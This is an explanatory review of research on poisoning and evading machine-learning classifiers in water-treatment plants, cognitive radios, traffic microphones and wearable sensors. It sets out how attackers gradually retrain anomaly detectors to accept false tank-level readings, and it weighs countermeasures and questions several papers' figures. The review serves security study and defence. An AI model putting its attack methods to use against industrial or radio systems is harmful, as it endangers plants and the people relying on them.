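Such a detector is a classifier with two classes, "normal" and "alarm", and its decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the smallest error in the window is exactly τ. Retraining does not change τ, but it moves the boundary by changing the reconstructions. Readings that raise no alarm join the training set as normal without a technician labeling them, so any false reading that raises no alarm gets the label the attacker wants.

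### Why the attacker has to go slowly

The attacker in these studies controls one sensor and wants to report a false water level so that the controller overfills a tank or pumps it dry. The controller and the detector receive the same value, so he cannot mislead one while showing the other a normal reading. Evading the detector without poisoning its training data is also hard, because the sensors he does not control still report true values.

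A simplified calculation shows how gradual poisoning gets round this. The researchers scaled every signal so that its normal range was 1 unit wide, and they usually set τ to 0.2. Suppose the attacker wants to report a level that is too high by A = 0.6. His first false reading can be off by only 0.2. If retraining moves the reconstruction a fraction p of the way towards that reading, the next one can go 0.2p further. The full false reading passes once the reconstruction has moved by 0.4. In general, the number of rounds is

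(A − τ) / (pτ)

With p = 1/4, that is 8 rounds. A threshold of 0.1 would raise the number to 20, because each step is smaller and the reconstruction has to move further.

A real autoencoder is less predictable. It examines overlapping sequences, so each false reading appears in several of them and has to be consistent with the readings around it and with the other signals. The retrained detector must also not raise alarms on genuine readings, or the operator will notice that something is wrong.

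### Two ways to choose the false readings

Kravchik and colleagues tested two methods. One, interpolation, starts from the normal signal and moves part of the way towards the false signal the attacker eventually wants to send. If the result would raise an alarm, the method takes a smaller step. Otherwise it adds the result to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there.

The back-gradient method treats the attack as a nested optimisation problem like the one for the digit images. An autoencoder has far too many weights for the optimality conditions that worked on support vector machines, so this method runs the training backwards, step by step, to estimate how changing the false data would have altered the final weights. Each round took 28 to 84 seconds on a rented server, depending on the method and settings, and the researchers consider both methods too slow for real-time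 use.

Both require an exact copy of the detector. The researchers assume the attacker knows everything about it, including its learned weights and retraining schedule. They defend this assumption by arguing that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems.

Each "poisoning sample" counted in the results is a sequence of readings long enough to cover the signal's natural cycle. In the tests with artificial signals, each sample covered two cycles of 500 time steps, or 1,000 consecutive readings of every signal. Adding one sample is therefore a much larger intervention than adding one false image or one false temperature reading.

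### Tests on artificial signals

For these tests, the researchers generated linked sine waves with some random noise and let the attacker falsify one of them for 40 time steps. The clean training set was as long as ten poisoning samples. The researchers stopped each attack after 300 attempts, mainly to limit the running time. With unlimited time, the methods could make the detector accept any change that its last layer allowed. But in a real plant, normal changes would gradually weaken the effect of such a slow attack, and the staff would have more time to notice it.

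The signal was easier to raise at its lowest point, where the false value can stay within the normal range, than at its peak. The largest successful changes were between 0.4 and 0.9 at the low point and between 0.3 and 0.5 at the peak. No change above 0.5 was possible at the peak, because the network's last layer cannot produce a value above 1.

The amount of false data needed varied widely. When the detector processed only two time steps at once, the interpolation method needed six samples for a change of 0.8. In another setting, the back-gradient method needed 123 samples, more than 12 times the original training set, for a change of 0.4 at the peak. In many of the tests, the attacker had to supply several times as much data as the plant had.

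### Seven attacks on a small water plant

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT) at the Singapore University of Technology and Design is a small working plant that purifies water in six stages. Its public data set holds 51 measurements per second, from seven days of normal operation and four days during which researchers carried out 36 attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven of these attacks, each falsifying a tank's water-level reading. A reading that is too low makes the controller keep filling the tank until it overflows, while one that is too high causes the tank to run empty, which can damage a pump.

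The recordings contain the false levels but not the true ones, so the researchers simulated the seven attacks by making the same kinds of changes to data from normal operation. For each attack, the detector modelled three or four related signals, and the attacker controlled only the level sensor.

The table gives the number of poisoning samples each attack required, first for interpolation and then for the back-gradient method. The last four columns show how many time steps the detector examined at once. A dash means the method found no solution within 300 attempts. The attack numbers come from the data set, and the tank numbers refer to the stage of treatment.

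| Attack | Threshold | 2 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: tank 1 level creeps up | 0.1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 4 / 11 | 8 / 9 |
| 7: tank 3 level jumps up | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 9 | 6 / 21 | 15 / 11 |
| 16: tank 3 level creeps down | 0.1 | 3 / 1 | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| 31: tank 4 level jumps down | 0.1 | 11 / – | 31 / – | 29 / – | 39 / – |
| 32: tank 3 level jumps up | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 10 |
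| 33: tank 1 level jumps up | 0.2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 6 | 11 / 9 | 19 / – |
| 36: tank 1 level jumps down | 0.2 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 4 | 35 / 8 | 32 / 9 |

Interpolation succeeded in 25 of the 28 settings and the more sophisticated back-gradient method in only 20. On the artificial signals, the back-gradient method had usually done better. The researchers think the back-gradient method's small steps suit closely linked signals, while interpolation's larger steps work better on real sensors, whose signals are less closely linked.

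Longer sequences made the attacker's work harder. For the six attacks that interpolation could always complete, the average number of samples needed rose from about 3 with two-step sequences to about 20 with 30-step sequences, probably because the false readings have to fit more genuine ones in a longer sequence.

The threshold mattered at least as much. At the usual 0.2, the two gradual attacks (3 and 16) needed only one or two samples at every sequence length, because such slow changes caused small errors to begin with. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1 for these two attacks and attack 31, attack 16 became impossible for sequences of 10 steps or more.

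Individual figures in the table warrant some caution. Attacks 7 and 32 both make the same sensor report a dangerously high level, yet at 30 steps interpolation needed 15 samples for one and 5 for the other. The number of samples needed apparently also depends on what the plant is doing during the attack.

### An earlier paper that found the detectors robust

A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), had tested both methods on ten SWaT attacks, including all seven in the table. Their conclusion in *Can't Boil This Frog* was much more reassuring, that detectors of this kind "cannot easily be manipulated".

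The researchers first used the false values as the plant had recorded them, and many were far outside the normal range. On a scale where 1 was the highest level seen in training, one tank sensor read 1.8 during an attack. Neither method could hide changes of that size. When they capped the attacks at lower values, four of the ten escaped detection. One of the four needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold of 0.2, and the methods could not hide it at a threshold of 0.1. For the other three, adding two related signals to the detector stopped the poisoning.

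The 2021 results do not support the idea that a detector should simply model more signals. For attacks 33 and 36, the later detector modelled the same four signals that had stopped the poisoning in 2020, with the same threshold and, in one test, the same two-step sequences. Yet with the better method, one sample was enough for either attack.

The main difference is probably the attack data. In 2020, the attacker had to make the detector accept recorded values that were often far more extreme than any in the training set. In 2021, the researchers instead altered normal data by no more than the width of the normal range. They also scaled the signals differently and trained the network until its errors were smaller. None of the papers tests these changes one at a time, so the explanation is uncertain, but it fits the results with artificial signals, where values beyond the normal range were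 harder to hide in both years.

The two papers' conclusions are more similar than their titles suggest. The 2021 paper shows that poisoning can work, but it also describes the detectors as having "a certain inherent robustness", because the attacker often needs more false data than there is genuine training data. The extended version repeats this judgement.

### Less knowledge and a plant that reacts

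In 2022, Kravchik and colleagues added data from a simulated water distribution network (BATADAL) and a scaled-down real one (WADI), and found a similar pattern. With two-step sequences, interpolation needed one sample on each. With 30-step sequences, it needed eight on BATADAL and failed on WADI, where the back-gradient method succeeded with 32.

They also tested attackers who did not know the detector's training algorithm. In 16 settings, the back-gradient method had successfully poisoned a copy of the detector trained with ordinary gradient descent. The same samples still worked in 13 of these settings when the real detector was trained with Momentum, and in 9 when it was trained with Adam. The paper's text gives the success rates as 40 and 28 per cent, apparently because it counts each setting twice. The correct figures are 81 and 56 per cent, so keeping the training algorithm secret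 protects the detector less than the text suggests.

A convolutional network, which looks for short patterns in the signals, gave much better protection than the autoencoder. Samples made for the autoencoder failed against it in all 70 tests. They reduced its error by a similar amount, but not enough to hide the attack.

A more basic limitation of all the tests on recorded data is that they leave out the plant's response to false readings. In a working plant, a controller that receives a false level opens or closes a valve, which changes the flow and the readings of other sensors. Unless the attacker anticipates these changes, the detector will flag them.

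The researchers studied this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that engineers use as a standard test. Its 20 automatic controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large ones triggered an immediate safety shutdown. The attacker wanted to cause a delayed shutdown in another part of the plant. However, the poisoning samples could shut the plant down too early, and the same false reading might cause a shutdown at one moment but not at another.

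The researchers had to train additional models to predict how the plant would respond. They also dropped the back-gradient method because its results were too erratic. Interpolation then succeeded in all four attacks they had designed, using 4 to 11 samples each. In three of the attacks, the poisoned detector raised no alarms. In the fourth, alarms fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining ones came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

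The plant's reaction did not prevent poisoning, and the number of samples stayed small. But the reaction made preparation far harder, because the attacker needed a simulator to practise on. The researchers conclude that results from fixed data sets do not show how an attack would perform in a live system.

### What the countermeasures cost

Lowering the threshold is the simplest protection. Kravchik and colleagues tried a range of thresholds against attack 7. Lower thresholds forced the attacker to use more samples, and below a certain value poisoning became impossible. In the simplified calculation above, lowering τ from 0.2 to 0.05 raises the number of rounds from 8 to 44.

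Lowering the threshold normally causes more false alarms, but on the SWaT data the researchers found that it could go as low as 0.05 without causing any. The setting of 0.2 was therefore four times as high as this plant required, and some of the attacks in the table may have succeeded only because the threshold was too high. Other plants may have noisier sensors and need a higher threshold. A low threshold can also defeat the purpose of retraining, because genuine changes in the plant may raise alarms, and the operator will then leave those readings out of the training data.

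Longer sequences also make the detector perform slightly worse. The researchers measured this on all the SWaT attacks with the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are genuine. The score was 0.846 when the detector looked at single time steps and between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40 steps. The F1 score alone cannot be used to tell whether the drop came from missed attacks or from false alarms, which matter differently to an operator.

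Long sequences seem to resist poisoning only when a check keeps suspicious readings out of the training data. On artificial signals, interpolation could not hide a change of 0.4 from a detector with 42-step sequences. But samples made for a two-step detector did poison the 42-step one when Kravchik and colleagues added them all to its training data without checking them. A plant that uses long sequences but retrains on everything it records may therefore gain little protection from them. Even with the check, each accepted sample resembles an ordinary change in the plant, so it would presumably be hard for a general outlier filter to find too.

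The third proposal is to run two detectors side by side, one with short sequences and one with long ones, and to raise an alarm if either finds a problem, so a false reading must get past both. On artificial signals, interpolation needed 8 samples to hide a change of 0.5 from a detector with two-step sequences, 5 to hide it from one with 22-step sequences, and 62 to hide it from the pair. For a change of 0.4, it needed 5, 3 and 12 samples, respectively.

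This is a large gain, at least for the bigger change, but the test covered only the simpler of the two methods and used only artificial signals. Because either detector can raise the alarm, the operator also has to deal with false alarms from both, and the researchers did not report how many there were.

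## False radio signals and a classifier that looks for free channels

The attacker in the water-plant studies had to take over a level sensor before falsifying its readings. Sending false signals to a radio receiver is easier, because its antenna picks up every signal on its frequency, whatever the source. This is a particular problem for cognitive radios, which share a channel with other users by measuring the received power and transmitting only when the channel seems free.

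Researchers use the name "spectrum poisoning" for two different attacks on these radios. In the first, called evasion, an attacker sends false signals to a trained classifier while the radio operates. In the second, the attacker changes the classifier by adding false measurements to its retraining data. Evasion produced the most striking result, a fall in throughput from 98.96 to 3.13 per cent of the ideal.

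### How the radio decides whether to transmit

The simplest way to check whether a channel is free is to add up the energy received over a short time and compare the total with a threshold. But noise and the way radio waves spread can make a free channel hard to tell from an occupied one. *Self-Adaptive and Robust Federated Spectrum Sensing without Benign Majority for Cellular Networks* (Pham, Dayaratne and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which a threshold was right about 60 per cent of the time and a neural network was almost always right.

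Shi, Erpek and colleagues (2019), in *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, simulated a radio that uses such a network. At the start of each time slot, the radio briefly measures the received power, and the network uses the ten most recent readings to classify the slot as "idle" or "busy". Earlier readings help because the channel's other user, a background transmitter, sends in bursts that can last several slots. If the slot is classified as idle, the radio sends its data, and the receiver confirms delivery with a short acknowledgement. In a test without an attacker, the network misclassified 3 of 403 busy slots and none of 97 idle ones.

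Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, describe the same simulation in more detail. The radio, its receiver, the attacker and the background transmitter stand at the corners of a square with sides of 10 units, and the attacker is diagonally opposite the radio. Everyone transmits with a power of 1,000, where 1 is the average power of the noise. Received power falls, on average, with the square of the distance. The radio's average reading is therefore:

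- 1 when nobody is transmitting
- 1 + 1,000/10² = 11 when the background transmitter is active
- 1 + 1,000/(10² + 10²) = 6 when only the attacker is transmitting.

The attacker raises the reading from 1 to 6 without touching the radio's software. The antenna adds up all the power that reaches it, including power from the false signal, so the software receives a correct measurement.

### False readings during operation

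The attacker transmits only while the radio is measuring, and only in slots where he expects the radio to deliver data. He predicts these slots with his own neural network, trained on power readings at his location and on whether an acknowledgement followed.

Without an attack, the radio delivered data in 95 of 96 idle slots, a throughput of 98.96 per cent. Under attack it did so in only 3, or 3.13 per cent, because the classifier classified the rest as busy. The attack did not change the classifier, and its inputs go back only ten slots, so the radio would recover within ten slots of the attacker's last transmission.

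The attack also uses little energy. If measuring takes up a tenth of each slot, jamming the data instead uses nine times as much energy per slot. Sagduyu and colleagues found that an attacker who used the same energy to jam data reduced throughput only to 41.67 per cent.

Shi and colleagues call this attack "spectrum data poisoning" because it contaminates the radio's measurements, but "poisoning" also means corrupting a classifier's training data, and the two meanings have since been confused. A 2024 review, *Deep Learning Frameworks for Cognitive Radio Networks*, describes under a single heading both adding false points during training and sending false signals that make an idle channel look busy. An operator needs to know which has happened, because restoring an older version of the classifier undoes poisoning of the training data but does nothing against evasion by false signals.

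### False readings in the retraining data

A radio like this needs retraining because its surroundings change. When Sagduyu and colleagues moved the background transmitter from 10 to 20 units away without retraining the classifier, false alarms (idle slots classified as busy) rose from 0 to 4.6 per cent, and missed detections (busy slots classified as idle) rose from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent.

To poison the retraining, the attacker again transmits while the radio is measuring an idle channel, but now the false readings become training data. In the square layout, labels come from the background transmitter's true state, so these slots are still correctly labeled "idle". Retraining on them teaches the classifier that a channel can be free even when the radio measures a strong signal. A real radio could not look up the true state of an unknown transmitter, so it would need another source of labels.

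Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, tested the attack in a different layout. The radio, its receiver and the attacker were in a line, 10 units apart, and the background transmitter was 15 units to one side of the receiver. The classifier had three hidden layers of 100 neurons and was first trained on 1,000 samples. In a related jamming attack, retraining added another 1,000 samples. The number was probably the same for spectrum poisoning, though they state only that it used the same network setting.

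The table compares the two layouts. The error rates for the square follow from the published counts.

| Layout and attack | False alarms | Missed detections | Throughput | Transmissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, no attack | 2.68% | 1.03% | 96.43% | 95.58% |
| Line, false readings in operation | 91.96% | 1.29% | 8.04% | 64.29% |
| Line, false readings in retraining | 65.18% | 29.64% | 46.43% | 33.77% |
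| Square, no attack | 0% | 0.5% | 98.96% | 96.94% |
| Square, false readings in operation | 96.9% | 0.2% | 3.13% | 75.00% |
| Square, false readings in retraining | 19.1% | 17.7% | 87.27% | 60.76% |

False readings during operation caused almost only false alarms, so the radio mostly stayed silent. Retraining on false readings caused both false alarms and missed detections. The percentages for the line layout correspond to 112 idle and 388 busy test slots. Before the attack, the radio transmitted in 113 slots, of which 4 were busy. After the poisoned retraining, it transmitted in 154 slots, of which 115 were busy, and 102 of its transmissions failed. A poisoned radio therefore also interferes with the background transmitter, although neither paper measures that harm.

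Poisoning did far more damage in the line layout than in the square. Signal strength may explain the difference. In the line layout, the radio's average reading is 4.1 when the background transmitter is active and 3.5 when only the attacker is, compared with 11 and 6 in the square. With readings as close as those in the line layout, a classifier that has learned to ignore the attacker's signal will easily miss the background transmitter's too. Neither paper tests this explanation, and each result comes from a single test of 500 slots.

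Poisoning adds little if the attacker can keep transmitting. In the square layout, false readings during operation reduced throughput to 3.13 per cent on their own, and to 2.72 per cent when the classifier had first been retrained on poisoned data. Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who wants to stop transmitting afterwards, so that there is no false signal to find.

### What the attacker cannot control

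The attacker in the digit experiments chose the value of every pixel, and the one-point backdoor needs a training point at a chosen position in feature space. A radio attacker has much less freedom. He decides when and how strongly to transmit, but random changes in the channel also affect what the radio measures. In these simulations a transmission can only add power, so he can make an idle channel look busy but not the reverse.

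The attacker also cannot set each training point's features independently. Each point contains ten consecutive readings, so one false reading ends up in ten training points. About one test slot in five was idle. If the attacker falsified the same share of readings during retraining, each new training point would contain two false readings on average. The papers do not report how many readings he falsified, but the attack poisoned more than a few training points, and nobody tested how few would be enough.

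The attacker can influence labels only indirectly. In the line layout, Sagduyu and colleagues also studied a radio that labels a slot "idle" if its transmission gets an acknowledgement and "busy" if it doesn't. Jamming the data in an idle slot changes its label to "busy", but jamming cannot change a "busy" label to "idle". Retraining on 1,000 samples collected under this attack raised false alarms to 53.10 per cent and missed detections to 31.96 per cent, and cut throughput to 46.40 per cent. The paper also reports that 85 per cent of transmissions succeeded, but its other figures imply about 30 per cent.

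Finally, the attacker measures power at a different place from the radio and sees acknowledgements instead of the classifier's outputs. These differences hardly mattered in the square layout, where his network misclassified 4 of the 95 slots with a successful transmission and 8 of the other 405. A real channel with many moving users would probably be harder to predict.

In another test in the line layout, the attacker imitated a high-priority user, whose signal makes the radio back off for two slots. In operation, this took 46 per cent fewer transmissions than the ordinary attack. But when the attacker used it during retraining, throughput fell only from 79.62 to 74.23 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the smaller number of false signals.

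### Deliberate errors as a defence

The attacker's predictions depend on the acknowledgements he overhears. Sagduyu and colleagues therefore programmed the radio to make deliberate mistakes, sometimes transmitting in a slot it had classified as busy or staying silent in one it had classified as idle. The mistakes change which slots end with an acknowledgement, which poisons the attacker's training data with misleading labels. The researchers placed the mistakes in slots that the radio's classifier had labelled with high confidence, where they expected wrong labels to do the most damage.

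The table shows the results in the square layout against false readings in operation.

| Deliberate errors, as a share of all slots | Throughput | Transmissions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.13% | 75.00% |
| 10% | 15.63% | 15.31% |
| 20% | 41.67% | 28.78% |
| 40% | 51.04% | 18.22% |
| 60% | 76.04% | 18.07% |
| 80% | 56.25% | 13.30% |

Throughput recovers to 76 per cent at best, and the radio causes a lot of extra interference. The figures for 60 per cent imply that it transmitted in 404 of the 500 slots and that 331 of those transmissions failed. The background transmitter was silent in only 96 slots, so at least 308 of the radio's transmissions took place while it was active. This is a poor result for a radio meant to avoid interfering with other users. The researchers propose a variant in which the receiver sends false acknowledgements or withholds genuine ones, which would avoid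 the extra interference, but they give no measurements for it.

The radio can search for the best rate of deliberate errors by trying different values. If there is no attacker, every deliberate error lowers throughput, so the search should end at zero. Sagduyu and colleagues tried such a search in the line layout against an attacker imitating a high-priority user, and throughput rose from 11.92 to 32.31 per cent at an error rate of 22 per cent. Error rates of 21 and 23 per cent gave throughput of only about 26 per cent, so the best result is probably partly due to chance.

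All these figures are for attacks during operation. Sagduyu and colleagues state that the defence gives similar results against poisoned retraining, but omit those results. Their energy budget would also allow the attacker to transmit every time the radio takes a measurement. He would then need no predictions, so the defence's deliberate errors would not hinder him, though constant transmissions would presumably be easier to notice.

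### Tests on real radio hardware

All these experiments used simulated signals. The researchers did run the radio's classifier on a small commercial computer, where each decision took 0.31 milliseconds. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used real transmissions to poison the retraining of a radio that looks for free channels.

Research on evasion has gone further. *Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) reports a live test on radio hardware against classifiers that recognise people's activities from Wi-Fi signals. Calculating each false signal took 0.6 milliseconds, well within the 20 milliseconds between samples. Success rates followed a similar trend to those in offline tests. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) covers evasion of classifiers that detect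 drones by their radio signals.

Work on poisoning relies more on simulation. In *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied receivers that decode data with a neural network and keep retraining it on pilots, which are symbols the receiver knows in advance. Because the receiver already has the correct labels, the attacker can falsify only the signal. The attacker planned the attack on a stand-in network, without any knowledge of the real one. In simulations, the attack made reception significantly worse when the channel changed quickly.

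In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) attacked a classifier that identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. They call the backdoor physical because the trigger comes from distortion in the transmitter's amplifier, but they simulated the amplifier. With 5 per cent of 10,000 training symbols poisoned, the trigger worked about 95 per cent of the time. The attacker also changed the labels, which someone with only a transmitter could not do.

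Other studies start from real signals but poison the data on a computer. Pham and colleagues used recordings from real radios and let compromised devices change the labels. *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping* (2026) also changes the labels but not the radar signals.

*SATversary* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to poisoning by radio. It studied a system that recognises satellite transmitters by small imperfections in their signals. The system stores an example message for each transmitter, accepts new messages that are similar enough, and replaces the example when an accepted message differs from it by more than a set amount. The paper calculated a chain of messages that moves the stored example, one accepted step at a time, from one transmitter's signal to another's. The attack is gradual, like the one on the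 water plant, but it changes the stored example instead of the network's weights.

The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the network's weights and the stored examples, but they cite earlier work suggesting that an attacker could get similar results with a stand-in network. The attack fails at strict acceptance thresholds if the attacker also wants the system to keep accepting the original satellite. The researchers worked with recorded messages from Iridium satellites and write that it "remains to be seen" whether off-the-shelf radio equipment could deliver the false messages.

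The closest thing to a hardware test involves radar. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* reports a prototype test of a backdoor in a system that recognises human activities, using metal reflectors to alter the signal. A backdoor requires poisoned training data, so this experiment goes beyond evasion. But radar measures echoes of its own signal, and changing those echoes with a reflector would not make an empty channel look busy.

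## Altered labels and compromised devices: street microphones and wearable sensors

A street microphone is as open to false signals as a radio antenna, but someone who can edit the labels on its recordings can poison a classifier without playing any false sounds. *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) tests this attack on a classifier that identifies passing vehicles by their noise. After training on data with 48 trucks relabelled as cars, the classifier mistook 95.7 per cent of test trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6 per cent.

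### Trucks relabelled as cars

The recordings come from a public collection made with fixed microphones at road junctions in Melbourne. Dahme used about 9,600 clips, each of a single vehicle: roughly 8,100 cars, 600 trams, 260 trucks, 260 buses, 250 motorcycles and 220 bicycles. Software turned each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time, and a small convolutional network learned to sort these into the six classes.

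The attacker picks trucks at random from the training data and changes their labels to "car". He needs write access to the annotation files, which a dishonest employee or labelling contractor might have, but no knowledge of the network. *MELAUDIS*, the paper that introduced the recordings, reports more than 1,200 hours of labelling work, so a project like this could well hire outside help. Dahme's tests used false labels and no spoofed microphones, so they don't show what an attacker could achieve with a loudspeaker at a junction.

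Dahme ran each attack three times with different random seeds.

| Labels changed | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6% | About 0% | Not given |
| 48 | 87.6% | 95.7% | 88.4–100% |
| 96 | 87.4% | 94.9% | 83.8–100% |
| 192 | 86.4% | 95.7% | 92.0–99.4% |

The 48 labels are 0.5 per cent of all the clips. Only about 70 per cent of the clips went into training, so the poisoning fraction is closer to 0.7 per cent. Both figures understate the attack, because the attacker relabelled 26 per cent of the roughly 182 trucks in the training data.

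### Why overall accuracy can hide a lost class

Let β be the trucks' share of the test data, a the share of test trucks that the classifier gets right, and b its accuracy on all other vehicles. Its overall accuracy is

βa + (1 − β)b

If an attack lowers the accuracy on trucks from a to a′ and leaves b unchanged, overall accuracy falls by

β(a − a′)

Since a is at most 1 and a′ is at least 0, the fall cannot exceed β. Trucks make up about 2.7 per cent of the clips, so a classifier that stops recognising them altogether loses at most 2.7 percentage points. For a class that makes up one clip in a thousand, the limit is 0.1 points.

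Strictly, the bound depends on the class's share of the test data, though Dahme states it in terms of the training data. The two shares are about equal if the data is split at random. Dahme writes that the bound holds for any architecture and any attack, but it also assumes that the attack does not harm the other classes. Under those conditions it applies to any sensor. Dahme points out that rare classes, such as pedestrians in thermal images at night or cyclists in car radar, are often the ones that matter most for safety.

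Dahme also calls attacks on rare classes "provably invisible" to anyone who monitors only overall accuracy. This is too strong, because the bound limits the size of the fall but does not account for noise in the accuracy measurements. The reported percentages fit 39 test trucks per run, which suggests a test set of about 1,440 clips. At that size, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. A fall of 2.6 points would look suspicious, and with ten times as many clips it would be unmistakable.

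An operator can also avoid the problem by checking each class separately. Dahme lists per-class scores as a safeguard that would catch the changed labels. If one of six classes vanished, the average of the six per-class accuracies could fall by as much as 16.7 percentage points. This check requires unaltered test labels, however, and an attacker with access to all the annotation files could relabel the test trucks as well.

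### How much the 48 labels explain

A classifier that always answered "car" would score about 84.4 per cent on these recordings. The clean classifier scored 3.2 points higher, a difference of about 46 of the 1,440 test clips. Depending on how many cars it got wrong, it may have recognised anything from a fifth of the other vehicles to all of them. Dahme does not report its accuracy on trucks, which could be almost anything. The only figure for how it handled trucks is the "about 0%" in the table, which is given without a count.

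The attack lowered overall accuracy by less than 0.1 points, if at all. If the clean classifier had recognised every truck, the drop should have been about 2.6 points. Assuming accuracy on the other classes stayed the same, the small drop means that accuracy on trucks fell by less than 4 points. The poisoned classifier got at most 4.3 per cent of trucks right, so the clean one would have got no more than about 8 per cent right.

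One possible explanation is that the clean classifier mistook most trucks for some other vehicle, perhaps buses, in which case the attack replaced one wrong answer with another. Another is that it already mistook most trucks for cars, and the "about 0%" is an assumption or a mistake. In that case, the false labels would have changed very little.

The most charitable explanation for the paper's result is that the classifier's gains on cars roughly offset its losses on trucks. Suppose that 182 trucks and k cars in the training data sound alike, and that the classifier gives them all whichever label is more common among them. Before the attack, it classifies them all as trucks if k is below 182. Relabelling 48 trucks leaves 134 clips labelled "truck" and k + 48 labelled "car", so it now classifies them all as cars if k is above 86. It then gets the 182 trucks wrong and the k cars right, so overall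 accuracy hardly changes if k is close to 182. The attack would then have worked just as Dahme describes, but this requires a coincidence, because k must be between about 175 and 182 to keep the fall in accuracy below 0.1 points.

The number of false labels made almost no difference. Over three runs, 95.7 per cent is 112 of 117 test trucks and 94.9 per cent is 111, so the results of the three attacks differ by a single truck. The largest attack is also impossible as described, because it relabels 192 trucks and the training data contain only about 182. If the software relabelled all of them, that classifier was trained without any examples labelled "truck", yet it did exactly as badly as the one that still had 134 correctly labelled trucks to learn from. Either 48 false labels are enough to stop the network from recognising most trucks, or it had learned little about trucks to begin with.

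A second experiment has the same weakness. Dahme drew a small white square in the corner of each relabelled spectrogram as the trigger for a backdoor. The poisoned classifier misclassified 94.87 per cent of test trucks as cars, with or without the square. Dahme argues that relabelling a quarter of such a small class destroys the class, so the trigger has no further effect. But a classifier that couldn't recognise trucks even before poisoning would give the same result.

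The poisoned classifiers mistook nearly every test truck for a car, but it isn't safe to conclude that the false labels caused these errors. The clean classifier's answers for the same 39 trucks would probably show whether they did.

### False labels from the people who wear the sensors

To change the truck labels, an attacker has to get into somebody else's files. This is often unnecessary with wearable devices, because the same person supplies both the readings and the labels. *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers that use a phone's motion sensors to tell whether its owner is walking, sitting or lying down. Developers can record volunteers in a laboratory and check the labels against video, but such datasets are small, and the one used in this study covers 30 people. Developers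 can get far more data by letting the public upload labelled recordings, but then anyone can upload falsely labelled ones. The researchers give the example of a system that calls for help after a fall, which an attacker might train to classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting down.

In their experiment, however, they chose a share of the training recordings at random and gave each a random wrong label from the other five activities. The full attack would repeat this many times and keep the most harmful set, but they tested only one random draw. The table gives the accuracy of four classifiers. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees.

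| Labels changed | Neural network | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| 1% | 93% | 83% | 92% | 93% |
| 5% | 77% | 65% | 84% | 83% |
| 10% | 71% | 63% | 80% | 80% |
| 15% | 39% | 35% | 56% | 55% |
| 20% | 27% | 27% | 45% | 45% |
| 30% | 19% | 18% | 27% | 27% |

These losses are hard to believe. With 30 per cent of labels changed at random, 70 per cent are still correct and each of the five wrong activities gets only about 6 per cent, so the true activity is still by far the most common label for any kind of movement. Even a decision tree that memorised every false label should score about 60 per cent, but the reported score is 18 per cent, barely better than guessing among six activities. Khan and Abusaqer's random forests lost less than a point when 20 per cent of image labels were wrong, while the random forest here lost 47 points.

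Part of the explanation could be that the test labels were false too. Shahid and colleagues head the results "Accuracy on the poisoned dataset", which leaves this possible. But the memorising tree would still score above 40 per cent on test data with 30 per cent false labels, so something else must have gone wrong, or the labels were not changed at random as described. Quoting these figures as the normal effect of random false labels would be an overreach.

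The researchers also tested a repair. The developer collects a small trusted set of recordings under supervision. For each uploaded recording, software finds the nine most similar trusted ones and replaces the uploaded label with the most common label among those nine. With 30 per cent of labels falsified, this brought accuracy back to between 82 and 89 per cent. Because the method replaces correct labels as well as false ones, the public contributes only recordings, and an attacker who falsifies those can still do harm.

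### Asking a language model to find the false labels

Shahid also worked on a later study, *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which looked for false labels without a large trusted set. The researchers gave language models a short run of raw sensor readings and its label, and asked whether the two matched. If the model found a mismatch, it had to name the right activity.

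The researchers distinguish random attacks from targeted ones. A random attack may label sitting as jogging, which is easy to spot. A targeted attack swaps the labels of activities that produce similar readings, such as sitting and standing. Shahid and colleagues had found that their classifiers confused those two activities even when all the labels were correct, so swapping them can look like an ordinary error.

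They used three public collections of phone and watch recordings. Each covers six activities, which gives 30 pairs of true and false labels. The table shows the lowest and highest scores across the three collections when the models received no labelled examples.

| Model | False labels detected | Right activity named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83–97% | 13–28% |
| Gemini | 90–97% | 16–32% |
| GPT-4 | 97–100% | 83–97% |

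Developers have since replaced all three models with much stronger ones. The main problem, though, is that every label the researchers showed the models was false, so a program that always answered "wrong label" would have detected 100 per cent of them. The second column suggests that GPT-3.5 and Gemini came close to doing this. Once a model has rejected the given label, five activities remain, and a blind guess is right 20 per cent of the time. Both models scored about that well, while GPT-4 did clearly better.

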